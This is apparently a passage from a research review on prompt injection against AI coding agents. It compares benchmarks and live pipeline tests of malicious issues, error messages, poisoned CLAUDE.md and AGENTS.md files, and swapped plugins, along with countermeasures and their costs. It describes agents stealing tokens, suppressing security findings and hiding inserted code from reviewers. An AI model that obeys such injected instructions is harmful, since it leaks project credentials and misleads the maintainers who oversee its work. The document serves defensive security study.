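A rule file is meant to instruct the agent, but an issue is harder to classify because the agent's job is to carry out the requests in legitimate issues. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested whether agents also carry out the requests in malicious ones, using Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code with two OpenAI models (GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

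Singh and colleagues started with six real issues from two Python projects and added requests for one of four harmful actions: installing a fabricated package, loosening the agent's own instruction files, leaving behind a script that calls the attacker's server, or overloading the machine. They placed the requests in the issue itself, a comment, a PDF, a website, a source file or the text description of an image. By also varying the wording and formatting, they produced 696 variants, which they ran on six combinations of product and model. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, a catalogue entry on the study, reports 2,776 harmful actions in 4,176 runs, which matches the researchers' overall rate of 66.5%.

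Daniel Vaughan's September blog post, *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), has a higher figure of 79% in its title but reports an overall rate of 66.5%. The higher figure applies only to Codex Desktop, where the rate averaged 79.2% across GPT-5.3 Codex (84.8%) and GPT-5.4 (73.6%).

Success rates also differed widely between the four actions. According to Daniel Vaughan's August post on the same benchmark, package installation succeeded in 96.6% of runs, edits to instruction files in 84.7%, hidden scripts in 59.8% and overloading the machine in 24.9%. Sonnet 4.6 refused all hidden-script and overloading attacks but accepted most of the package installs and instruction-file edits. Installing a package is an ordinary part of fixing a bug, so a model that looks for alarming requests has little reason to flag it.

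The 4,176 runs are less informative than 4,176 distinct scenarios would be, because most variants behaved like copies of each other. Translating the request, changing its capitals or shrinking its font made no measurable difference, and five of the six delivery routes had the same success rate of 72.2%. The sixth, image descriptions, had a success rate of 16.7%. Six issues and four actions make 24 distinct scenarios, and that number is a better guide to how far the result might carry over to other projects. Every run also used the same developer request.

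In IssueTrojanBench, a harmful request sits inside an otherwise legitimate issue. An issue can also be harmful as a whole, with nothing hidden in it. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, wrote such reports for SWE-agent, an open-source agent that turns bug reports into patches. In one tactic, a language model reads the change that fixed a known vulnerability and writes a plausible complaint that the fix breaks legitimate uses, and the agent responds by removing the fix.

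The usual advice about untrusted text is hard to apply to this attack. Even if Ferrybook stripped HTML comments and labelled every issue as outside data, the complaint would still work, because the maintainers want the agent to act on bug reports. The agent would have to recognise that the requested change is unsafe in order to refuse it.

SWE-agent produced a patch that served the attacker's aim for 46 of the 51 reports (90%). Not all of those patches were dangerous, because two of the five tactics only waste effort. One of these two gets the agent to add a harmless, unrelated file. The best filter applied before the repair blocked 47% of the reports. Checks on the finished patch, which included an automated review by Copilot and a code scanner, were effective in 58% of cases and often needed a person's help. The attacker's costs were low, since the model that helped write the reports runs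 on a consumer graphics card. The study's main limits are that it covers one repair agent and counts patches whether or not a project would have merged them. The researchers also developed their tactics on one project, Django, and reran them on the others, so the 51 reports are not independent of one another.

A patch that breaks the software would probably fail Ferrybook's tests. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* describes an attack that succeeds only if the patch fixes the reported bug, passes every test and contains a recognised type of vulnerability. The attacker adds a request for the vulnerability to a harmless issue. Because such a patch passes the tests, Ferrybook's review agent would be the only remaining check before an automatic merge.

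### Error messages during a repair

A bug-fixing agent runs the program, reads the error, changes something and tries again. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attacks this loop. The attacker controls a service the project depends on, such as a backend run by another team. When the agent calls it, the service returns an error message that attributes the failure to something in the agent's own environment and presents a harmful action as the fix. The paper calls this direct injection because a live component delivers the text, although it is indirect injection under the usual definition.

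The researchers built a small to-do-list application in four programming languages and asked agents to repair a failing test. They ran each combination of ten attacks, five models and four languages 15 times, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 runs (94.8%). Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable model, at 99.0%, and GPT-5.4-mini the least, at 86.3%. The choice of programming language made a difference of only 1.6 percentage points.

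Each attack counted as successful only if it had a specific effect. For credential theft, for example, an exact fake key had to reach a server that the researchers controlled. An agent that only described or printed the harmful command did not count as compromised. These conditions are stricter than AIShellJack's, so loose scoring can't explain the higher rate.

The choice of harness may partly explain how often the attacks succeed. Fu and colleagues ran the main experiment in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, then repeated it on the Python application in two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, with default settings. The attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and from 98.0% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. The drop varied widely by action. Installing an untrusted package still succeeded in 93.3% of runs in Codex and all runs in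 Claude Code, while changing file permissions and adding a login key for the attacker never succeeded in either.

A live service can also send its message repeatedly. In one attack, it sent a message describing many failures as normal and instructing the agent to retry 100 times. The successful runs used about 2,000 times as many tokens as the same task without an attack. The harness did not limit the number of steps. A pipeline with a time limit or a spending cap would stop the loop earlier.

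In another test, the message led the agent to copy the malicious instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent ran that file, followed the instruction and copied it into another file, and the chain reached five agents with each of the three models tested. Fu and colleagues present this as evidence that an instruction can spread this way, but they don't estimate how often it would. The same could happen in a pipeline like Ferrybook's, because its agents read what other agents commit.

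The attacker in these tests has a stronger position than a stranger with a GitHub account. The nearest equivalent at Ferrybook would be the author of a package whose error output the coding agent reads. The application is very small, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that production systems would show the same rates.

### Changing one factor at a time

A controlled benchmark is most useful for comparing two conditions that differ in one respect. An artificial project may affect the overall rate, but if both conditions use the same project, it can't by itself explain the difference between their rates.

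Fu and colleagues made such a comparison by putting byte-for-byte identical text from three of their attacks in each of three places. In every run, the developer asked the agent to look at the relevant source, so the text always reached the model. They ran each model 45 times per place.

| Where the identical text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Document written before the task | 4 (8.9%) | 1 (2.2%) |
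| Log of the current failure | 16 (35.6%) | 26 (57.8%) |
| Error returned to the agent's own request | 42 (93.3%) | 44 (97.8%) |

A low success rate with poisoned documents therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise a malicious instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the instruction in all but one of 45 runs when it was in a document and followed it in all but one when it was in an error message. The difference is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. An agent may give more weight to a message that explains its latest failure. It may also see the message more often, because a live service can send it again after each retry.

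A control condition can also show whether the attack caused an action. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from their GitHub census offline against five models, once with the hidden HTML comments and once without. They counted an action only if the hidden text had caused it, which prevents the kind of false success that Shaw found. They gave the models simulated tools and recorded each requested call without running it, so this design measures whether a model starts to comply, not whether harm follows.

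The evidence on whether the product matters is mixed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested attacks from files inside a repository, using GPT-5.4 in two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode. The rates below are comparable only within a row.

| Model and study | Rate in one product | Rate in another |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | Cursor 69.1% | Copilot 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Liu and colleagues) | Cursor 73.9% | Copilot 41.1% |
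| GPT-5.4, asked to run tests (*Beyond the Payload*) | Codex 51.3% | OpenCode 11.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Singh and colleagues) | Codex Desktop 84.8% | Cursor 84.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Singh and colleagues) | Cursor 41.1% | Claude Code 41.1% |

The product made a large difference in the first three rows and none in the last two. Liu and colleagues' results also show that models can't be ranked without considering the product they run in, since Gemini was somewhat more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but clearly less vulnerable in Copilot.

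In IssueTrojanBench, by contrast, Singh and colleagues report that nearly all refusals came from the models and not from the products around them. In Daniel Vaughan's breakdown of the 1,400 blocked runs, the model openly refused in 82.9% and treated the source as untrustworthy in 17.1%, and the product's own controls stopped none. He lists only five combinations of product and model, but the totals work out exactly if the sixth is Cursor with GPT-5.4 at 73.6%, the same rate as in Codex Desktop. Each model's rate would then be the same in every product. That could happen if each of the 24 basic scenarios nearly always ended the same way, which would also explain why rewording had no effect.

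These findings can be reconciled if a harness affects an attack without blocking any calls. The harness supplies the system prompt and tool descriptions and selects which files the model receives, all of which may change how the model responds to a malicious request. A study that counts only blocked calls would attribute the resulting refusal to the model. None of these experiments isolates that mechanism, but they do show that a maintainer can't assume a model tested in one product will behave the same way in another.

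The user's request can matter just as much. In *Beyond the Payload*, attacks placed in a test file succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the user asked Codex with GPT-5.4 to run the tests, but in 5.0% when the user asked it to fix a bug. When the task was to prepare the development environment, the rate varied from 17.5% to 37.5% across four phrasings, but with about 40 runs for each, that gap could be chance. Liu and colleagues also varied the user's request, including the task itself, and 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded each time. Their payload was in a rule file, which the agent found and followed even when the user didn't mention it. An agent has less reason to act on a test file if its task doesn't involve running the tests.

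The attacker's phrasing mattered greatly in some tests and had no effect in others. When Liu and colleagues changed how the rule file introduced the same 20 commands, the number of successes ranged from 0 to 19. Fu and colleagues replaced explicit commands with general repair advice in three attacks that Codex and Claude Code had mostly resisted. Success rates rose from 0–13.3% to 33.3–73.3%, although each rate rests on only 15 runs. The products had therefore resisted the original wording more than the action itself. IssueTrojanBench's translations and font changes had no effect, probably because they changed the request's appearance but not its meaning or apparent purpose.

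Fu and colleagues also compared two defences that consist only of text in the agent's prompt. They paired each attack with a legitimate request that needed the same or a similar ability, to measure benign utility as well.

| Defence and model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning, GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
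| Detailed policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed policy, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning, which told the agent that error messages might contain unsafe instructions, did little to protect Claude. The detailed policy banned the kinds of action that the attacks required. It stopped most attacks, but it also stopped GPT-5.4-mini from completing about four in five legitimate requests. Even these results may overstate how well the policy works, because the people who wrote it knew which attacks it would face. *CodeIPI*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows this kind of trade-off by separately scoring an agent's resistance to injection, its completion of the bug fix and its detection of the attack.

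### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The overall results range from under 1% to nearly 95%, with error messages at the top. As the table shows, the studies have too little in common for these results to rank the attacks by danger.

| Study | Attacker's channel | Trials | Success condition | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Shared rule file | 2,826 runs | Editor runs at least part of the harmful command | 41.1–84.1% | Automatic approval; models from early 2025 |
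| Singh and colleagues | Issues and linked material | 4,176 runs | Agent carries out the harmful action | 66.5% | Six original issues |
| Przymus and colleagues | Bug reports that openly ask for the change | 51 reports | Patch serves the attacker's aim | 90% | One repair agent; some aims harmless |
| Fu and colleagues | Error messages from a live service | 3,000 runs | Attack has its specified effect | 94.8% | One small application |
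| Dziemian and colleagues | Part of one outside source | 271,588 tries | Harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | 0.5–8.5% by model | Mixes coding with other agents |

Dziemian and colleagues' public competition has by far the lowest rates, although its attackers had unusual advantages. They competed for a share of $40,000, saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack, and knew exactly which action they had to cause. In the coding scenarios, they could place text in comments, configuration files or pull request descriptions, and the projects included copies of real open-source software.

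The concealment requirement, the single turn in which the agent could act, and the decision to count every try also lowered the rate. Fu and colleagues ran ten finished attacks repeatedly, so their denominator includes few unsuccessful experiments. The competition's rates also cover other kinds of agent, so it would be a mistake to quote them for coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because a real attacker would know less about the conversation. The point about information is reasonable, but the best attackers could exceed the reported rate, which averages attempts by skilled and unskilled participants. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers also found reusable strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

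Developers' own figures are similarly hard to compare with benchmark results. Anthropic reported zero successes in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, while IssueTrojanBench reported 41.1% for Sonnet 4.6, with one run per variant. Both figures could be accurate, because they cover different models, permissions and attacks. IssueTrojanBench includes many requests to install a package, which are easy to mistake for normal work. A maintainer can't use Anthropic's result as evidence that an agent would refuse to install such a package.

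To compare two products fairly, a team has to run the same attacks on both with the same model, task and permissions. Even then, the average attack success rate may not show which is safer. Fu and colleagues tested Codex and Claude Code with different models and found overall rates less than three percentage points apart. But theft of a login key succeeded in 93.3% of runs in Codex and 60.0% in Claude Code, while the endless-retry attack succeeded in 46.7% of runs in Codex and 80.0% in Claude Code. A project that keeps valuable credentials on its runners would prefer the Claude Code results, while one mainly worried about a large bill from endless retries would prefer the Codex results.

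## Experiments that run attacks in live pipelines

A benchmark can show that a model follows a malicious instruction, but harm to a real project also depends on when GitHub starts a workflow, which credentials it puts on the runner and what the agent's sandbox blocks. In a live pipeline test, the real platform determines these details. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a framework for such tests, which they first published in June 2026 and later revised.

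### How GitInject runs an attack

For each run, GitInject creates a public repository and adds a real workflow, some source code and the secrets the workflow needs. It then opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, waits for GitHub to finish the workflow, records the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository, so they never attacked anyone else's project, and they paid for the model calls themselves.

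They tested five workflows, two with Anthropic's agent and one each with OpenAI's agent, Google's agent and Cline, an open-source coding agent. Four are unmodified copies of published examples. The fifth is Google's example, which the researchers changed to use the pull_request_target trigger. Ferrybook uses the same trigger, and Google documents it with a security warning.

Six of the eleven named attacks use an instruction file, either to steal a credential or to stop the review agent from reporting a flaw. Four use the text of a pull request or issue. The last, denial of wallet, uses a very long pull request description to run up the project's model bill. The researchers tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, each with one or more models and five runs per model. They counted a combination as confirmed if the attack worked with at least one model.

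| Where the attack text is | Combinations tried | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | 7 | 7 |
| Text of a pull request or issue | 12 | 4 |
| Pull request text meant to run up the bill | 4 | 4 |

Three of the four confirmed combinations in the middle row worked only with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. In one of them, anyone could start Cline by mentioning it in a comment, and the agent then listed the owner's private repositories in its public reply.

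A script decided most outcomes by checking the state of the repository on GitHub, for example whether a token had appeared in a comment, so injected text that misled an agent couldn't change the scoring. In the six combinations that target the agent's judgement, an attack succeeds when a warning is missing from the review, so Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged those instead. The attacks also misled this model, so it matters that the researchers read every reported verdict themselves.

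### Trusted instructions from an unmerged pull request

The central finding is that real workflows have the same weak point as Ferrybook's review job, where the harness loads its trusted guidance from the unmerged pull request that the agent is about to review. The attacker puts the poisoned rule file directly in the pull request, whereas AIShellJack's attack depended on a developer copying one into a project.

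Isbarov and colleagues confirmed this with CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's and GEMINI.md for Google's. Anthropic's workflow component included an instruction to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. In the credential attacks, the agent followed instructions in its file to read a token stored on the runner and include it in its public review. With Google's agent, the researchers also obtained the model key, although the harness removes that key from the processes it starts. When they put the same request for the key in the pull request's description instead, it failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models.

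The attacks on the agent's judgement try to stop it from flagging a vulnerability, rather than to steal anything. The pull request adds a security module that compares a secret token with the one a visitor submits, and the comparison stops at the first wrong byte. Someone who measures response times can work out the token one byte at a time. That takes at most 256 guesses for each of 32 bytes, or 8,192 in total if the timings are clean, instead of up to 2²⁵⁶ guesses for the whole token. The pull request also adds an instruction file saying that the agent shouldn't flag such comparisons because a separate security team reviews them.

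In its review, Claude said that the token comparison was handled appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers ran the same pull request without the instruction file, Claude found the flaw. This is good evidence that the file caused the omission. The attack is hard to filter because a large project might really divide its reviews between teams, and its maintainers might write much the same sentence.

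A project's exposure depends partly on which event triggers its workflow. Developers usually guard against malicious pull requests by choosing GitHub's ordinary trigger. Isbarov and colleagues argue that this trigger protects less than it used to, because the agent already has the privileges and the fork only needs to supply text. But a fork's run under that trigger doesn't get the model key, so the agent can't start. A stranger could therefore attack the Claude or Codex review workflow only in a project that has supplied the key some other way or switched triggers, as Ferrybook has.

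By default, Anthropic's component also requires write access to the repository to start the agent, according to a copy of its documentation page, *Security*. The page labels the option to let anyone start it as risky.

### The two channels compared by model

The study's clearest comparison is between instruction files and ordinary pull request or issue text. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding denial-of-wallet attacks and the tests with Cline.

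| Model | Attacks through an instruction file | Attacks through pull request or issue text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

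Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but four of those six followed the instruction file. A maintainer who tested GPT-5 only with malicious pull request descriptions would wrongly conclude that it was safe in this workflow.

Each attack worked on a given model either in all five runs or in none. By the Wilson interval, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of 56.6% to 100%, and no successes with a rate of up to 43.4%. An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. Five runs can therefore show that an attack can work, but five failures are weak evidence that a model is safe from it.

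No attack gave mixed results across its five runs, so most of the true success rates are probably close to 0% or 100% for the exact text used. An attack with a true rate of 50% would give five identical outcomes in only one of every 16 sets of five runs. If many of the true rates were near the middle, some attacks would almost certainly have succeeded two or three times out of five.

To check whether the outcomes depended on exact wording, Isbarov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each channel, then ran each paraphrase once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases in instruction files worked, and all 20 in pull request descriptions failed. These results support the difference between channels more strongly than rerunning the original text would have, but they cover only one workflow and one model. The paraphrases also kept the attacker's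 goal and were not revised after failures, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who adapts.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both channels, which shows that a model can reject at least some malicious instructions in a file that the harness has marked as trusted. The result doesn't show that a model would reject all of them, especially one that reads like an ordinary division of labour, so it doesn't refute the paper's main claim that the weakness is structural. Isbarov and colleagues argue that a project's real conventions have to reach the agent somehow, and that a channel the agent could freely ignore would be useless for that. On this view, no model can reliably tell a genuine preference from a malicious one.

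The table also doesn't show that newer models will solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most capable Gemini model in the study, and it followed both attacks. Two attacks per model are too few to reveal a trend, and the researchers don't claim one. They can't tell whether resistance came from a model's training, its general ability or the provider's system prompt.

Opus 4.7 was still vulnerable to denial of wallet in all five runs. In that attack, the agent is told to do its normal job at great length, which gives it less reason to refuse. A pull request cost the project $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111, if GitHub didn't slow the attacker down first. That would annoy most maintainers, but a stolen publishing token could do far more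 damage.

The researchers repeated two instruction-file attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets where users can also open pull requests. Both attacks worked on both platforms, so the weakness isn't specific to GitHub. This makes sense because the harness loads the file and the platform only delivers it. But the researchers wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves and used only Anthropic's agent. They did not test Bitbucket, Jenkins, self-hosted runners or GitLab's own AI product. One delivery route also had the same outcome on GitHub and GitLab but a different one on Hugging Face, so results from one platform may not hold on another.

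### What the simulators missed

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether a simulation would have predicted their live results. They wrote ten attack tasks for delivery pipelines and adapted them for three existing benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. All three give the agent imitation tools, so a command returns a made-up result. The researchers combined the ten tasks with five models and two jobs for the agent (reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build), which made 100 combinations. They kept the 69 that all three simulators could represent and that had a matching live result, and they call each of these a channel.

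In live execution, 14 channels succeeded and 55 failed. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 successes (71.4%), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. Each simulator ran each channel five times and produced the same result every time, so random variation can't explain the misses.

Overall agreement nevertheless looks high because most of the channels fail. A program that predicted failure for all 69 would agree with the live result 55 times, or 79.7% of the time, but would never find a working attack. The useful measure of a security test is therefore the share of real attacks it finds. InjecAgent and ToolEmu can't score above 79.7% on overall agreement, and AgentDojo, with its four correct predictions of success, could reach 85.5% at most.

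The simulators miss attacks because six of the ten tasks need something that exists only on a real runner, such as a stored access token, a model key in a running process or an instruction file that the harness loads as trusted. The simulated command line returns nothing or an error, so the attack fails even if the model is willing to carry it out. Two other tasks produce false positives because the simulators let the agent read a token from its environment or send data to an outside server, while on the real runner the sandbox hides the token and the network blocks the connection. The last two tasks are controls that a simulator can represent properly.

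This choice of tasks also limits the result. A suite made up mostly of tasks like the two controls would have given much lower miss rates. The comparison establishes that these simulators can't detect attacks that depend on the state of the runner, but it is a poor estimate of how often simulators miss attacks in general. The 14 successes are also a small sample, and they aren't independent because they share tasks and models.

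### Does simulated research mislead?

Many published attacks on agents in pipelines have never run from start to finish on a real platform. The argument against relying on them is that each attack has to pass four independent barriers: the attacker must be able to start the workflow, the text must reach the model, the model must comply, and the credentials on the runner must allow something harmful. A study that models only whether the model complies can report attacks that the other barriers would block. It can also overlook attacks that would work, as the missed successes show.

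One of GitInject's discarded attacks shows how testing from the repository owner's account can cause a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed one on a workflow that repairs failed builds. A pull request would add a failing test whose error message would persuade the agent to move a release's version label to new, unreviewed code. Anyone who installed that version by its label would then get the attacker's code. The attack worked in all five runs from the owner's account. From an outside account, the workflow never started, because it checks for pull request details that GitHub omits for forks. The researchers dropped the attack because only someone who could already push code to the repository could use it.

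The researchers say that a simulation would have reported a serious vulnerability here, and this seems right, since nobody would think to simulate that rule before running into it. But live tests can also mislead if they are run from the wrong account. The first five runs were live, and they would have misled the researchers if they had not repeated the test from the account that an attacker would have.

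Static analysis, which examines workflow files without running them, faces the same objection. Wang and colleagues used it to find a dangerous path in GitHub's official collection of starter workflows, where one workflow sends an issue's text to a model and pastes the model's summary into a shell command, on a runner whose token can write to issues. The file shows that a stranger's text can influence that command, but not how often a model would return a harmful summary or what else on the runner would hinder an attack. Still, pasting model output into a shell command is a flaw worth fixing whether or not anyone has exploited it, and static analysis can search far more repositories than a live test could.

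Isbarov and colleagues concede that better simulators would narrow the gap. A simulator could include the stored token, the sandbox's rules and the special treatment of instruction files, now that live runs have revealed them. GitInject itself uses partial simulation. A live run typically takes one to two minutes, so the framework can rebuild the agent's prompt offline and test a candidate attack in under five seconds, then confirm a promising one on GitHub. The two methods seem to work best together, with live runs used to correct the simulator whenever their results differ. But a simulator can reproduce only the platform behaviour that its developers know about, and platforms keep changing.

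Those changes also affect live results. If a provider alters a model, a workflow component or the way GitHub handles credentials, a later team that repeats the experiment may get a different result even if neither team made a mistake. A temporary repository also lacks much of what surrounds a real project, including maintainers who might notice an odd pull request. GitInject shows what the platform and the agent do together, which is narrower than what would happen to Ferrybook on an average day.

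### Countermeasures and what they cost

Maintainers can make several workflow changes without waiting for a better model. The easiest is a one-line setting that stops GitHub's checkout step from saving the access token on the runner. It doesn't reduce functionality, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it even for projects that don't use agents. However, it removes only that token, and other attacks can still reach the model key.

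A second control is to limit the agent's tools. If the review agent can't run general shell commands, the credential attacks in the study fail even when the harness loads the malicious file. This is a real drawback for workflows that need a shell, such as those that run tests. The control also works only if every remaining tool is safe. Microsoft (2026) found in a lab test that Anthropic's agent isolated shell commands but did not isolate its file-reading tool in the same way. Anthropic closed this gap on 5 May 2026.

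Limiting an agent's tools doesn't stop attacks on its judgement, because those attacks don't need commands. A project can stop them by removing instruction files from the checked-out copy or blocking pull requests that change them, but this also blocks honest updates to the project's guidance. Blocking only Markdown files may not be enough, since Google's agent can load custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test these as attack routes, but they are concerned that a project's list of blocked files can go out of date with the next release, because the provider decides which files the agent trusts.

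A cleaner approach is to let the agent read the pull request but take its instructions from the main branch. For `pull_request_target`, the documentation for Anthropic's component recommends a setup like this, with the main branch checked out as the working directory and the pull request's files in a subfolder. Anthropic has also built part of the protection into the component. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a related flaw in which a pull request's configuration file could run code on the runner. Version 1.0.74 fixed it by restoring the `.claude/` folder and `.mcp.json` from the base branch before the agent starts. The entry doesn't mention CLAUDE.md, so maintainers should check how their installed version treats that file.

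A project can also use an author filter to run the agent only for known contributors, which blocks outside attackers but excludes legitimate outsiders too. Limiting the length of pull requests caps the cost of denial of wallet, though it also rejects some large but legitimate requests. If the agent's review is only advisory, the agent can't merge anything, but it could still leak a credential or mislead the person who reads the review.

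Isbarov and colleagues tested combinations of workflow controls against nine of the eleven attacks. They left out the two attacks that arrive through issues because the controls apply only to pull requests. To measure benign utility, they used five legitimate review tasks, including finding a real vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting outdated documentation. They ran each attack and task five times under each configuration.

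| Configuration | Attacks that worked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Inexpensive combination | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full combination | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The inexpensive combination stopped seven of the nine attacks, but the agent completed one fewer legitimate task. The stored-token setting and the tool limits alone can't account for that result, because neither affects the four attacks that target the agent's judgement. The full combination also stopped the last two attacks, but reduced the number of completed tasks by one more. For Ferrybook, which releases code that other people install, the full set may be worth having if a person can take over the reviews that the agent no longer handles well.

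The undefended attack success rate of 100% (nine out of nine) in the first row is a baseline for the comparison and doesn't measure how vulnerable pipelines are. The researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded and paired each with a workflow and model on which it worked. This is a sensible way to test a defence, since an attack that fails anyway can't show whether the defence did anything.

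The study's data give lower figures with other denominators. The study confirmed 15 of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, or 65.2%. If each model counts separately, 23 of the 54 listed outcomes were successes, or 42.6%. These figures don't estimate a general success rate either, because the attacks weren't a random sample of those that real projects face. Adding resistant models to the study would also lower the 42.6% figure without making any pipeline safer.

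The zero in the bottom row has a similar limit, because nobody revised the attacks to get around the full combination. Some of the protection should survive an adaptive attacker, since a token that was never saved to the runner can't leak from there. The figures for benign utility are even less certain, because four out of five and three out of five differ by only one task. Ferrybook's maintainers would learn more by running either combination on a few dozen of their own past pull requests before adopting it.

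## Demonstrations that configuration can change after it was reviewed

GitInject's poisoned pull requests are one case of configuration drift, in which the running configuration differs from the reviewed one. Drift can also happen without a pull request, when the reviewed files stay the same but something changes on the runner, in a plugin's repository or on another company's server.

Configuration often drifts from its reviewed state without an attacker. A maintainer might widen a token's permissions to rescue a failed release and forget to narrow them again. An attacker can make the same change deliberately and has a reason to hide it. A nightly check will find the forgotten permission, but it may miss an attacker's change that lasts for a single job.

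| What can drift | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | An agent edits AGENTS.md while fixing a bug | A package writes new instructions during a build |
| Plugins and tools | A plugin updates itself | Someone who controls the plugin's repository swaps its code |
| Workflow files | A step follows an outside branch, and its owner changes the code | Someone takes over that branch |
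| Permissions | A maintainer widens access and forgets | Injected text leads an agent to turn off confirmation prompts |
| Model version | The provider points a model name at a newer model | An altered setting selects a weaker model |

Some of these changes never appear in the project's history. Red Hat (2026) points out that an outside tool server can change what it returns to an agent without a commit, review or pipeline run. An approval can also stay in force after the content it covered has changed. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* (Antunovic) reports that three coding agents carry a user's approval of a project folder into every later session.

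Changing the model can matter as much as changing a file. In the GitInject experiments, GPT-5 followed both instruction-file attacks and GPT-5.4 followed neither. If a provider moved Ferrybook from one to the other, the pipeline's exposure would change without anyone editing anything, and any earlier attack success rate would apply to a model Ferrybook no longer used.

### A package that rewrites the agent's instructions

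NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a package changed an agent's instructions during a task. NVIDIA's AI red team wrote a Go library and added it to a tiny program that prints a greeting. They then asked OpenAI's Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off.

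During the build step, the library checked whether it was running inside a Codex environment. Anywhere else it behaved normally, so a developer who tried it on a laptop would have seen nothing wrong. Inside Codex, it wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the user's request, and describe the pull request as if it fulfilled that request. Codex followed the instructions and inserted the delay, along with a request in a code comment that any agent summarising the pull request not mention it.

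Git had no record of the new AGENTS.md, so a maintainer who read only the project's committed files wouldn't have found it. Cutting off internet access didn't prevent the attack, because the library was already part of the project and the result left through the pull request.

OpenAI acknowledged the report and, according to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond what a compromised dependency already poses.

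That reply is reasonable because the attack begins with hostile code running in the agent's environment, which NVIDIA itself calls the key prerequisite. Such code could edit the program directly, or pause for five minutes each time the program called it. In this scenario, the agent let the attacker do little that the library couldn't already do.

The reply is weaker when the altered instructions reach somewhere the hostile code can't. In the invented attack on Ferrybook that began with the 29 February report, a package running in the coding job altered the AGENTS.md that the review agent later loaded. The package's author could then influence the review job, which has a token that can merge changes, even though their code never ran there. This was possible only because the harness treats the file as trusted.

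Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that the Shai-Hulud malware family added start-up commands to the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. Uninstalling the infected package can leave those commands in place, because the settings are stored outside it. This matters most on developers' own machines and on runners that a project keeps between jobs. On a disposable runner, the settings file is deleted when the job ends unless somebody commits it.

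OpenAI is therefore right about how the attacker gets in, but its reply understates how far the attack can reach afterwards and how long it can last. A red team could test whether the instruction file matters in its own pipeline by running the same hostile package twice, once with permission to write instruction files and once without. If the attacker does the same harm both times, the instruction file adds nothing in that pipeline.

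### A pinned plugin that someone can swap

Plugins give an agent extra tools or instructions. A marketplace lists where to fetch each plugin and can pin it to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. After someone reviews that snapshot, every user should receive the same code.

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, showed that this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit from Git, the version-control system, but never checked which code it received. Git allows names that look like commit hashes, so whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the request ambiguous. The first three agents would then install different code and still report a successful pinned install. Gemini CLI failed through a different ambiguity, with the same result.

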